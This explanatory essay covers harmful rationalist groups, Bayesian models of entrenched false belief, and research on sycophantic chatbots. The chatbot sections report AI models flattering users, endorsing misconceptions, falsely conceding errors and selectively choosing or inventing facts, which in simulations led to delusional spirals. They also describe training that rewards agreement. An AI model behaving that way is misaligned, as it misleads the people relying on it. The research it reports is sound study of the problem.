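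Leverage Research, an organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, had a theory meant to explain how all of a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Its members charted each other's minds and practised saying aloud what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them, treat the report as a discovery, and end the relationship. When the theory proved inadequate, some members turned to other practices and began to speak of "demons", at first as a metaphor for mental habits that pass from one person to another. Over time, many came to believe in the occult literally. Members had to take each other's demons into account when dividing chores such as buying groceries, and rival factions eventually fought each other with rituals.

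In Black Lotus, a group that camped together at the Burning Man festival, the leader taught that everyone outside was selfish and deceitful, and explained every choice an outsider made by some hidden motive. One former member considered this worse than anything else that happened there, including the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again. Popper's acquaintances in Vienna could also explain anything anybody did, but they did not usually live with the person who supplied the explanations.

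Leverage also had teams that stayed fairly normal, mostly those working on something outside the group, such as a cryptocurrency. The worst-affected teams spent up to ten hours at a stretch analysing each other. Brennan thinks an outside goal keeps people in touch with reality because they can check their results, such as whether a program runs. This fits Salamon's point about tutoring, but steadier people may have preferred outside projects in the first place.

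### The Zizians

The Zizians are by far the best known of these groups. Outsiders call them that after Jack LaSota, who is known online as Ziz. Early in 2026, The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* described the members as bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and the treatment of animals. It linked the group to six deaths and reported that seven people were in jail in three states and that no case had yet been tried. The table combines two Associated Press reports, WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) and WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

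| Place and date | Who died | Criminal charges |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2022 | A member of the group, during an attack on a landlord | Two other members were awaiting trial in January 2026 |
| Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Rita and Richard Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026; she has denied killing them |
| California, January 2025 | The same landlord | Prosecutors charged another member with killing him |
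| Vermont, 20 January 2025 | The border agent David Maland and a member, Felix Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland; another agent shot Bauckholt |

Youngblut could face the death penalty. Prosecutors say she opened fire without warning when agents stopped her car. Her lawyers dispute the official account of the lead-up to the shooting. They say agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid when they decided to remove the pair from the car by force (NEPM, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that a hearing in late September was the first in the case for more than a year.

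The authorities call LaSota the group's leader, but prosecutors have not charged her with any of the deaths. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian report on a November hearing, says she has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition. Her lawyers deny that she and her friends are a cult and say she rejects the name Zizian.

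Brennan has no doubt that doctrine led to the violence, and points to an unusual version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when someone threatens them. Members had argued for it for years before anyone died. It draws on the familiar argument that enemies have no reason to make threats if they can predict that threats will never work, which is also a good reason to ignore the basilisk. But an armed officer who has never heard of the theory will not be deterred by it, and fighting back is likely to be fatal, whereas ignoring an imaginary threat carries little risk.

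Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, because it has no former members to interview. The courts have not established who did what, let alone why. The landlord was the main witness in the case about the earlier attack on him, so whoever killed him may have wanted to stop him from testifying, a motive that does not depend on decision theory. The Zizians are the best-known case, but until there are trials, they are poor evidence about what ideas can do to people.

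### Doctrine, isolation or vulnerability

Many people in the harmful groups were poor, mentally ill, traumatised or cut off from their families. Mike Blume was also vulnerable when he joined one of the quieter groups, an early rationalist group house called Benton House. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed, and he believed as firmly as anyone that the future depended on him. He told Brennan that this belief got him out of bed to learn programming. His housemates helped him become more independent, and he recovered. So the doctrine does not always harm vulnerable people who adopt it.

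Isolation seems to make more difference, since it removes the people who would notice a mistake. Members with money and somewhere else to live could object or leave, and could have good memories of the same group. But isolation does not explain why one group came to believe in demons and another in a cynical theory of human motives. Those particular mistakes came from the groups' doctrines, which may also have caused some of the isolation, since people who think that outsiders are selfish or that ordinary experts are fools have less reason to listen to them. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that such rationalists do hand over their thinking to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

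These ideas were therefore probably part of the reason things went wrong, though nobody knows how large a part, and in that modest sense they look like cognitive hazards. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which apparently did no harm, and thinks the community as a whole works well. Nobody has counted the readers who took Yudkowsky's essays seriously and came to no harm, or the equally troubled people who went wrong in communities with quite different ideas.

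### The price of a warning label

Anyone who concludes that an idea is dangerous has to decide whether to say so, and to whom. The ban on discussing the basilisk shows one drawback of secrecy, because it kept a bad argument from its critics as well as its victims. If an idea is wrongly labelled dangerous, such a ban stops the people best placed to discover the mistake from examining it. Similarly, a Zande household could not find out whether the oracle worked without the proper words, because it would not waste good poison on the test.

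Secrecy also gives power to whoever decides what is secret. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to classified information gain status from it and so tend, perhaps sincerely, to see publication as dangerous. A group leader who says an idea is too dangerous for ordinary members gives them a reason not to check it and a reason to admire him, and they cannot tell whether he is protecting them or himself. Outsiders can misuse such labels too, since it is easier to call a rival's theory a mind virus than to answer it, and readers could not use Dawkins's comparison to tell an infected believer from one who had weighed the evidence differently.

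Bostrom does not conclude that people should always publish everything, and withholding information has sometimes worked. In the 1980s, dramatic newspaper reports of suicides on the Vienna underground seemed to lead to more suicides there. In 1987 psychiatrists asked journalists to report the deaths more briefly and without dramatic detail, and the number fell sharply. The psychiatrists published their guidelines and figures, so other people could challenge both. Researchers running a blind trial also withhold information, but they agree beforehand on what to hide and for how long, and they reveal it when the trial ends.

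## Mathematical models of how careful reasoners get stuck, 2001 to 2021

Someone can apply Bayes' rule correctly to every piece of evidence and still hold a false belief for years. Between 2001 and 2021, researchers described several ways this can happen, and most can be shown in models small enough to check by hand.

### A telephone that never clicks

Suppose a man gives a 20% probability to the theory that someone is tapping his telephone. The line sometimes clicks even without a tap, but he thinks a tap would make it click far more often. He puts the probability of a call without clicks at 0.2 if the line is tapped and 0.8 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a call without clicks is 0.25, so one such call should lower his probability of a tap to about 6%.

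He then reasons that a professional would use silent equipment. If so, a silent call is equally likely whether or not the line is tapped, and his estimate stays at 20% however many silent calls he makes. Later he reasons that anyone tapping a line would keep it in good repair, so a tapped line should click even less than an ordinary one.

| What he assumes about a tap | Silent call if tapped | Silent call if not | Belief after one silent call | Belief after ten |
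|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is noisy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6% | Almost 0% |
| It makes no noise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% | 20% |
| It makes the line quieter | 0.95 | 0.8 | 23% | 58% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. His mistake was to keep the full 20% when he moved down the table after hearing the silence. Before the first call, he should have asked how likely a listener was to have silent equipment. If he had said one in ten, his 20% would have been made up of 18% for a noisy tap and 2% for a silent one. The silent calls soon rule out the noisy tap. Silence is equally likely with a silent tap or no tap, so the odds between those two stay at 2 to 80, and the probability of a tap falls to about 2.4%.

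The extra assumption saves the theory from refutation but leaves him with about an eighth of his original confidence in it. A man who had good reason to put the chance of a professional at nine in ten would end with about 18% confidence in the theory. A friend who kept pointing out that the line was silent would find both men equally stubborn.

In the last row, silence counts in favour of a tap, so a click has to count against it. The probability of a click is 0.05 with a tap and 0.2 without one, so a single click should bring him down from 58% to about 26%. In practice he would probably take the click as proof of a tap, so that either result strengthened his belief. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this pattern "inevitable belief reinforcement". Their example is a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next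 spin gives red, black or green. No consistent set of probabilities allows this. The prosecutors in Moscow made the same mistake when they treated both confessions and denials as evidence of guilt.

### Choosing what to blame

The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, asks when a careful reasoner should blame an auxiliary hypothesis and spare the main theory. In the simplest case, the two together rule out some observation, and then somebody observes it. At least one of them must be false. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to divide the blame:

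new P(theory) = P(theory) × [1 − P(auxiliary)] / [1 − P(auxiliary) × P(theory)]

P(auxiliary) is the probability that the side assumption is true if the theory is true. In the 1840s, Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory and a set of side assumptions, including that no unknown planet was pulling on it. The table below uses invented starting figures to show the probability of Newton's theory after astronomers have seen Uranus stray.

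| Earlier confidence in Newton's theory | 50% sure there is no other planet | 90% sure there is no other planet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

Astronomers had good evidence for Newton's theory and little for the idea that they had found every planet, so the top left figure is probably closest to their situation. Their confidence in the theory would fall only from 90% to 82%. If the two beliefs were independent at the start, their confidence that there was no other planet would fall from 50% to 9%. It was therefore reasonable for Le Verrier to look for Neptune and, at first, for Vulcan. But each failed search for Vulcan made the planet's existence less probable, which moved astronomers towards the right-hand column.

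An excuse can also be tested separately. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen that suggested atoms were giving off particles, but Ernest Rutherford's assistants, doing similar experiments, did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick tested whether Pettersson's observers were unreliable by having them count under conditions in which no particles could appear. They reported about as many flashes as before. Rutherford's side could have called the observers unreliable without testing them, much as the believers in N-rays told Wood that his eyes were not sensitive enough.

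Conspiracy theories tend to need further assumptions to defend their earlier ones. Gershman's example is a Holocaust denier who has to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If he says those people emigrated, he must explain away the immigration records, and if he says officials falsified the records, he must explain why they did. If five such assumptions each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all five were true would be 17%.

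The formula favours the theory, because it assumes that whatever replaces the failed assumption predicts the observation perfectly. Most replacements fit less well. An unknown planet, for instance, explains the observation only if it is in the right place. Gershman argues that people's everyday theories do tend to make this kind of assumption, since people expect a few causes that work every time. When researchers showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only sometimes, the children inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

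An experiment by Gershman and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people divide blame sensibly. Players chose between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. Some players knew that a rich benefactor sometimes swapped the contents for gold, and others knew that a bandit sometimes swapped them for rocks. The benefactor could account for gold but not for rocks, so rocks were better evidence about the mine, and players who knew of the benefactor did learn more from rocks. Players also tended to be optimistic overall. Gershman says that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and that it is unresolved whether people are rational in this way.

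### Why the same evidence can drive two people apart

In *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), by Jern, Chang and Kemp, two managers learn that an employee scored 50 on an aptitude test. Alice knows the top mark is 60 and thinks better of the employee. Bob assumes the score is a percentage and thinks worse of the employee.

If Alice and Bob agreed on how probable the score was for a good employee and for a poor one, they would have the same likelihood ratio, and their beliefs would have to move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart only because they disagree about a third variable, the top mark, which affects what the score means.

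Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both sides became more confident in their views, and psychologists have often cited this as a clear case of irrationality.

Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't deter crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it does. Both believe that if most experts are right, each study gives the correct answer 90% of the time. They also believe that if most experts are wrong, the experts' bias offsets the effect of the facts, so a study is equally likely to come out either way.

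Two studies will then contradict each other 18% of the time if the experts are right (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 50% of the time if they are wrong (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). So when Alice and Bob read two contradictory studies, they both have reason to think that the experts are wrong. For Alice, this means:

P(contradiction, if it deters) = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.436

P(contradiction, if it does not) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.244

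Her likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so her belief that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%. Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

Nobody asked the participants in the 1979 experiment what they thought of experts, so Jern and colleagues claim only that the participants might have reasoned this way. Opinions about experts do seem to matter elsewhere. Gershman writes that *Rational Irrationality* (2016), by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, showed that the belief that scientific reporting is biased can lead people to discount evidence of climate change.

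The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, objects that this kind of model leaves out predictable shifts in opinion. A perfect Bayesian can't expect to become surer. If Alice knew that reading more studies would take her to 88%, she should be at 88% already, so her rise after a contradictory pair has to be balanced by falls after other results. Yet people can often predict which way a choice will shift their opinions, as when someone decides to live among committed conservatives. Dorst doesn't conclude that these people are irrational, but thinks that defending their rationality means giving up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

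### The shopkeeper who stopped giving credit

People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they seldom find out when something was better than it first seemed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

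Suppose a shopkeeper lets customers take goods home and pay later. This is worth doing if at least half of them pay, and in fact 70% would. She starts with an estimate of 50% and revises it after each customer, using the same formula as Zollman's scientists, with *a* and *b* both set to 1. She gives credit as long as her estimate is at least 50%.

If the first customer doesn't pay, her estimate drops to a third and she stops giving credit. She also stops later if the customers who haven't paid ever outnumber those who have. The probability that she eventually stops is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. Shopkeepers who stop have calculated correctly, but they are refusing credit to customers who would mostly have paid, and they will never see the payments that would change their minds.

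A shopkeeper who trusts customers too much soon finds out, because if only 30% of them pay, she will stop trusting them after two or three on average. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) describes the general pattern, in which learners who avoid what looks bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. A similar bias can arise even if they choose the worse-looking option less often instead of avoiding it entirely.

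Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but has a drawback. If the shopkeeper began as though three customers had already paid and one had not, her risk of wrongly giving up would fall from 43% to 8%. But in a town where only 30% pay, she would give credit to seven or eight customers on average before stopping.

Managers may behave similarly. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, cites a 2016 study in which Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin found that managers borrowed and invested less after working at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. This fits the model, but the managers were not assigned to those firms at random, and living through a bankruptcy may have made them dislike risk without changing what they believed about it. The summary also cites research by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning on why people underestimate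 how trustworthy others are. People who wrongly distrust strangers avoid them, so they never find out that they were wrong.

Other people can break the trap. A friend or an employer may insist that someone try what she has been avoiding, and the shopkeeper's successor may give credit because nobody warned him against it. Isolated people get fewer of these nudges, which is another reason a false belief may last longer in a closed group.

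### When the expectation changes the experience

The shopkeeper would learn something if she tried again, but in *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2021) describes people who try again and still don't learn. A man terrified of dogs spends an hour in a room with a friendly Rottweiler. It sits and wags its tail, but he is so frightened that he hears its whine as a growl, and he remembers the hour as another dreadful encounter with a dog.

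Alexander gives no equations, but one mistake that would produce this trap is counting the prior twice. Suppose the man is 95% sure that the dog is dangerous, which is odds of 19 to 1. The dog's calm behaviour is a quarter as likely from a dangerous dog as from a safe one, so his odds should drop to 4.75 to 1, or 83%. If he mistakes this still strong impression of danger for a new observation and multiplies his original odds by it, he gets 19 × 4.75, or about 90 to 1, so seeing a calm dog raises his confidence that it is dangerous from 95% to 99%.

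If he had started at 75%, the same mistake would have left him at 69%, so he would have made some progress. The dividing line in this example is 80%. That could explain why therapists often begin with something less frightening, such as photographs or a puppy in a cage.

Psychologists have good evidence that expectations affect what people feel. In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed people dots that supposedly represented earlier participants' ratings but were actually random, then applied heat to their forearms. People reported more pain from the same heat after seeing high ratings. High ratings also increased their estimates of other people's pain and of the effort a mental task took. The 111 participants across the three tasks learned less from experiences that contradicted the dots, and the effect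 faded only modestly over three days.

*Hacking the Predictive Mind* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Marieke Jepma and colleagues. Participants first learned to associate shapes with pictures of high or low temperatures. They then received the same heat after every shape, and their expectations and pain reinforced each other.

This kind of colouring slows learning but does not stop it. Suppose someone expects a pain of 90 out of 100, the heat alone would cause 10, and what he feels is an average of the two with four fifths of the weight on the expectation. He feels 74, which is less than he expected, so he should expect a little less next time. Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out that he would stay stuck only if the expectation had all the weight, which they consider implausible. Learning less from contrary experiences makes the effect last longer. The pain experiments don't show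 Alexander's stronger version, in which a pleasant meeting with a dog makes a fear of dogs worse.

The idea that political and religious opinions work like phobias is also a conjecture. Alexander treats the death penalty experiment as a sure sign of a trapped prior, but Alice and Bob could produce the same result without distorting what they read. He also mentions *When Prophecy Fails*, whose account of the flood group Kelly has since challenged. In Park and colleagues' experiment with discs, the bias came in after perception. Alexander accepts that enough evidence would probably free almost anyone from a trapped prior. The comparison with phobias is encouraging here, since most people who complete a course of gradual exposure improve.

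### How often people get stuck

A single worked example can prove that someone can get stuck without being stupid or dishonest, but it can't prove that this is common. Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities in their models and found that the beliefs of two ideal reasoners moved apart in roughly 5 to 12% of trials. Nobody knows whether the probabilities people use resemble random ones.

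They also tested 417 people on a medical puzzle in which the right response was sometimes to become more confident. A patient has one of four diseases, divided into two classes, and a chart shows how common each disease is. One test points to the most common disease, and the other points to a very rare one in the other class. The tests can't both be right, so a careful reasoner mostly discounts the rare disease and becomes more confident in the more common class. When the researchers reminded people that one test had to be wrong, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only the two classes.

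Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the puzzle with 314 people. An ideal reasoner would have raised their confidence from 65% to 83%. Again, a larger share of people became more confident than in the control group (45% against 31%), but the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups. A second study, with 1,206 people, gave a similar result. People's answers best fit a model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at once. At least in this puzzle, people's limited attention made their views move apart less than those of ideal reasoners would have.

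The philosopher Mandelbaum doubts that any Bayesian model captures how people change their beliefs, and argues that they change them mainly to protect their sense of who they are. Gelpí and colleagues tested for something like this in their second study by telling half the participants that one answer would raise their taxes by 5%. This made no detectable difference to how participants used the test results. But an imaginary tax is a small loss compared with a career or a circle of friends, so the study can't rule out that people protect the beliefs they have built their lives around.

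## Chatbots that agree with their users, 2023 to 2026

False beliefs last longer when nobody contradicts them. Friends and colleagues often challenge such beliefs, but hundreds of millions of people now also discuss their ideas with chatbots, which tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it comes at least partly from the way companies train the models.

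### How training rewards agreement

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make it a helpful assistant, a company may show people two answers to the same message and ask which they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a second program, the preference model, to predict how highly people would rate any answer. The assistant then produces more answers, the preference model scores them, and the company adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters like agreement even slightly more than correction, the assistant may learn to agree much of the time, because the adjustment favours the higher score however small the margin.

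Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When an assistant answered a question correctly, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 then wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether ratings were responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons between answers, made by human raters for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and few other features predicted their choices as well. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

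The researchers also used Claude 2's preference model to score answers to 266 popular misconceptions. Answers that endorsed the misconception scored higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answers, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

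Training on these scores increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before this stage of training, so human ratings can be only part of the cause.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found the evidence against human raters weaker than it had looked. They note that a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. In the three large collections of human comparisons they examined, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The collections differed most when users were wrong. When users made unsound moral claims, visitors voting on a public website preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a collection designed to study the values of people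 in five countries preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. A company can therefore reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which raters it uses and what it asks them.

Companies also use AI models as raters, which can introduce sycophancy in another way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on such instructions for 20 values, which they had picked because they expected them to increase sycophancy. For every value, the model agreed inappropriately more often when trained to follow the instructions than when trained to do the opposite, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. Values chosen at random increased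 sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

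The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The users' approval was poor evidence of quality, because people would probably have liked the new version whether it had become more helpful or merely more flattering.

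### A model of a delusional spiral

A delusional spiral is a long exchange with a chatbot in which the user grows steadily more confident of a false belief. Journalists have described several in detail. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a person who follows Bayes' rule exactly could fall into such a spiral. Earlier researchers had asked whether people who reason this way could develop polarised opinions.

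In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. They are in fact safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot looks up two facts that she cannot see. Each is either alarming or reassuring. Because vaccines are safe, a fact is alarming with probability 2/5. If they were dangerous, the probability would be 3/5.
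3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The researchers varied the share of flattering replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous.

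A naive user believes that the bot is impartial. For her, an alarming report has a likelihood ratio of (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5. Every answer that validates her fear therefore multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and every reassuring one divides them by 1.5. She starts at odds of 1 to 1, so after *n* more alarming answers than reassuring ones:

odds that vaccines are dangerous = 1.5ⁿ

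She needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99% sure. Eleven extra alarming answers bring her to about 86 to 1, and twelve bring her to about 130 to 1, which makes her 99.2% sure.

If the bot is impartial, three fifths of its answers are reassuring, and the chance that alarming answers ever outnumber reassuring ones by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends. If the bot always flatters the user and may invent facts, it confirms whichever opinion she states first, which makes her more likely to state it again. Half of these users ended up sure that vaccines were dangerous, while the other half became just as sure that vaccines were safe, on evidence that was no better.

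Even when only a tenth of a bot's replies were flattering, spirals were more common than with an impartial bot. The researchers also tried a bot that made up facts at random, whatever the user had said. It misled fewer naive users than the flattering bot did, so made-up facts alone do not account for all the harm.

### Why true facts can mislead more easily than invented ones

An obvious remedy is to stop the bot from making things up. In the next version of the model, a flattering bot still chooses which of two facts to report, but both are true. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can support her unless both facts are reassuring, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. It can therefore agree with her 64% of the time. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

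| Chance that a reply agrees with the user | She states the false view | She states the true view |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial bot | 40% | 60% |
| Flattering bot that reports only truths | 64% | 84% |
| Flattering bot that may invent facts | 100% | 100% |

The restriction helps naive users considerably but does not fully protect them. If every reply is flattering, a user in the model has about a 15% chance of eventually becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 50% when the bot may invent facts. The danger increases as she becomes more confident, and once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that belief often enough that most replies strengthen it.

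Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how the bot flatters people but not how often, and who tries to estimate the frequency as they talk. She was much harder to mislead. When most replies were flattering, she noticed, discounted them and stayed unsure about vaccines. But when between a tenth and a half were flattering, she still reached false certainty more often than she would have with an impartial bot.

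Combining the two remedies did not remove the problem either. If at least a fifth of the replies were flattering, informed users again went wrong more often than with an impartial bot. They were more vulnerable to a bot that told only truths than to one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that it is harder to detect when a bot is selecting facts than when it is inventing them.

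The table supports this. A bot that invents facts can agree with the user every time, which soon looks suspicious. A bot that reports only true facts looks more honest, because it sometimes has nothing flattering to report and has to contradict the user. Users who are wrong and are flattered with true facts hear agreement 64% of the time, compared with 60% for users who are right and talk to an impartial bot, so neither group can easily tell which one it is in.

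She could find out by arguing the opposite case. The flattering bot would then agree with her 84% of the time, and the impartial one 40%. But in this model she states the opposite view less often as she grows more confident, which is when she most needs the comparison.

### How far the model applies

The paper's title refers to ideal Bayesians, but the naive user is ideal only in that she does the arithmetic correctly. She is certain that the bot is impartial, so no number of suspiciously agreeable answers can change her mind about that. The informed user is a fairer test of careful reasoning, and she does fairly well. If she starts at 50% and her assumptions about the bot are right, she can wrongly reach 99% in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of flattery she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases matter when so many people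 use chatbots. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

The user in the model also has only one source. If she could consult someone else, one strong piece of evidence would undo much of the harm. Suppose she is 99.2% sure that vaccines are unsafe, then sees a large trial whose result is a hundred times more probable if they are safe. Her odds fall from 130 to 1 to 1.3 to 1, or about 56%. This helps only if she looks at the trial and does not ask the bot to explain it away.

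The question has only two possible answers, so every reason to doubt that vaccines are safe is also a reason to think they are dangerous. On most real questions, people can doubt one answer without accepting its opposite, or decide that they don't know. On the other hand, the model probably underestimates what a real chatbot can do with true facts, because its bot chooses from only two. With ten, it would find at least one alarming fact more than 99% of the time.

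Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that each reply contains a single fact. Real chatbots usually give several considerations at once, including some the user may not welcome.

### What flattery does to people

The best-known experiments on flattered users concern quarrels. A forum on the website Reddit lets people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Researchers gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one writer who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

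In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute like these and read an AI answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers decided at random whether the chatbot would take the participant's side.

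After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had taken their side felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. For imagined disputes, the differences were 62% and 28%. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain how they changed people's minds.

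The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title added an experiment with 801 people. Some believed the answer came from a person, and others knew it came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Labelling a text as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect readers, though a warning that the text may be flattering could still help.

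The main weakness of these experiments is that the other chatbot disapproved of what the participants had done instead of staying neutral. Flattery may have made people more stubborn, criticism may have made them more contrite, or both. The researchers had tried neutral answers, but participants often took those as approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided this difficulty by including people who did not talk to a chatbot. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary AI model, or talk to one instructed to be more flattering.

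The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their first leaning, and the two sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who had decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The more flattering model brought people together less, but it did not push them further apart than if they had decided alone. Of the 249 researchers who answered a survey, 82% had expected the ordinary model to drive people apart.

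Someone who leans towards a view has probably already thought of the main reasons for it. If a chatbot gives her five arguments for her view and three against, the three may be the only ones new to her. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't get this benefit, because each reply contains one fact and she treats every fact as new.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more flattering model less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery. The studies made different comparisons, and people may well prefer a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel to one that blames them, yet still dislike one that is more flattering than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

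Their results are the strongest evidence against the idea that an agreeable chatbot usually makes people's judgement worse. But the tasks were short, and the participants had leanings rather than convictions about questions such as where the stock market was heading. Neither team followed people through weeks of conversation about something that mattered to them.

### One and a half million conversations

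Records of ordinary use can show what people use chatbots for outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic. An AI model sorted the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read users' private messages.

They looked for conversations that could distort a person's judgement or actions in three ways:

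| Type of distortion | What happens | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user may form false beliefs about the world | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement | The user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance |
| Action | The user lets the AI make personal decisions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life |

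Severe distortion of reality was the most common severe type, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

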